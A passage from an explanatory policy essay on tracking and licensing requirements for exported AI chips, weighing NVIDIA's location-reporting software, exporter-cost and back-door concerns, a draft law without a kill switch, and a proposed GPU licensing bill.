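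Fleet Intelligence weakens the argument that tracking cooperative customers is infeasible, but it is much less effective against determined smugglers because they control the servers it runs on.

### Costs to exporters and fears of back doors

Opponents also argue that tracking would drive customers to other suppliers. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, which he thinks hurt the American industry. He fears the same for AI chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

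The satellite example shows that customers can react badly to export rules. Huawei's sales are weaker evidence against tracking, because the United States already restricts what NVIDIA can sell in China. A tracking requirement matters more in countries where customers can choose between American and Chinese chips. In those countries, an exemption that let buyers obtain more chips if they accepted tracking could offset some of the harm.

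Some customers might fear that a security mechanism would let the chip maker or the American government spy on them or switch off their hardware. Software that only reports a chip's location poses less risk than a mechanism that can disable the chip. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA designed its monitoring software without any means of disabling GPUs, to prevent concerns about back doors. NVIDIA also says that the software is open source and that customers can audit it.

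The draft law takes a similar approach. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft does not require a kill switch and prohibits features that could weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. It leaves stronger measures, such as reducing a chip's performance, to a later study.

These protections also limit what the Act could achieve. If the government discovered that a chip had reached a forbidden buyer, it could investigate, but the chip would keep working. A fixed pod needs chips that reject unauthorised connections, and customers would have to trust that nobody could misuse this feature.

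Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. This would be much closer to the controls that a pod limit requires, but the licence issuer could stop a customer's chips by refusing to renew their licences.
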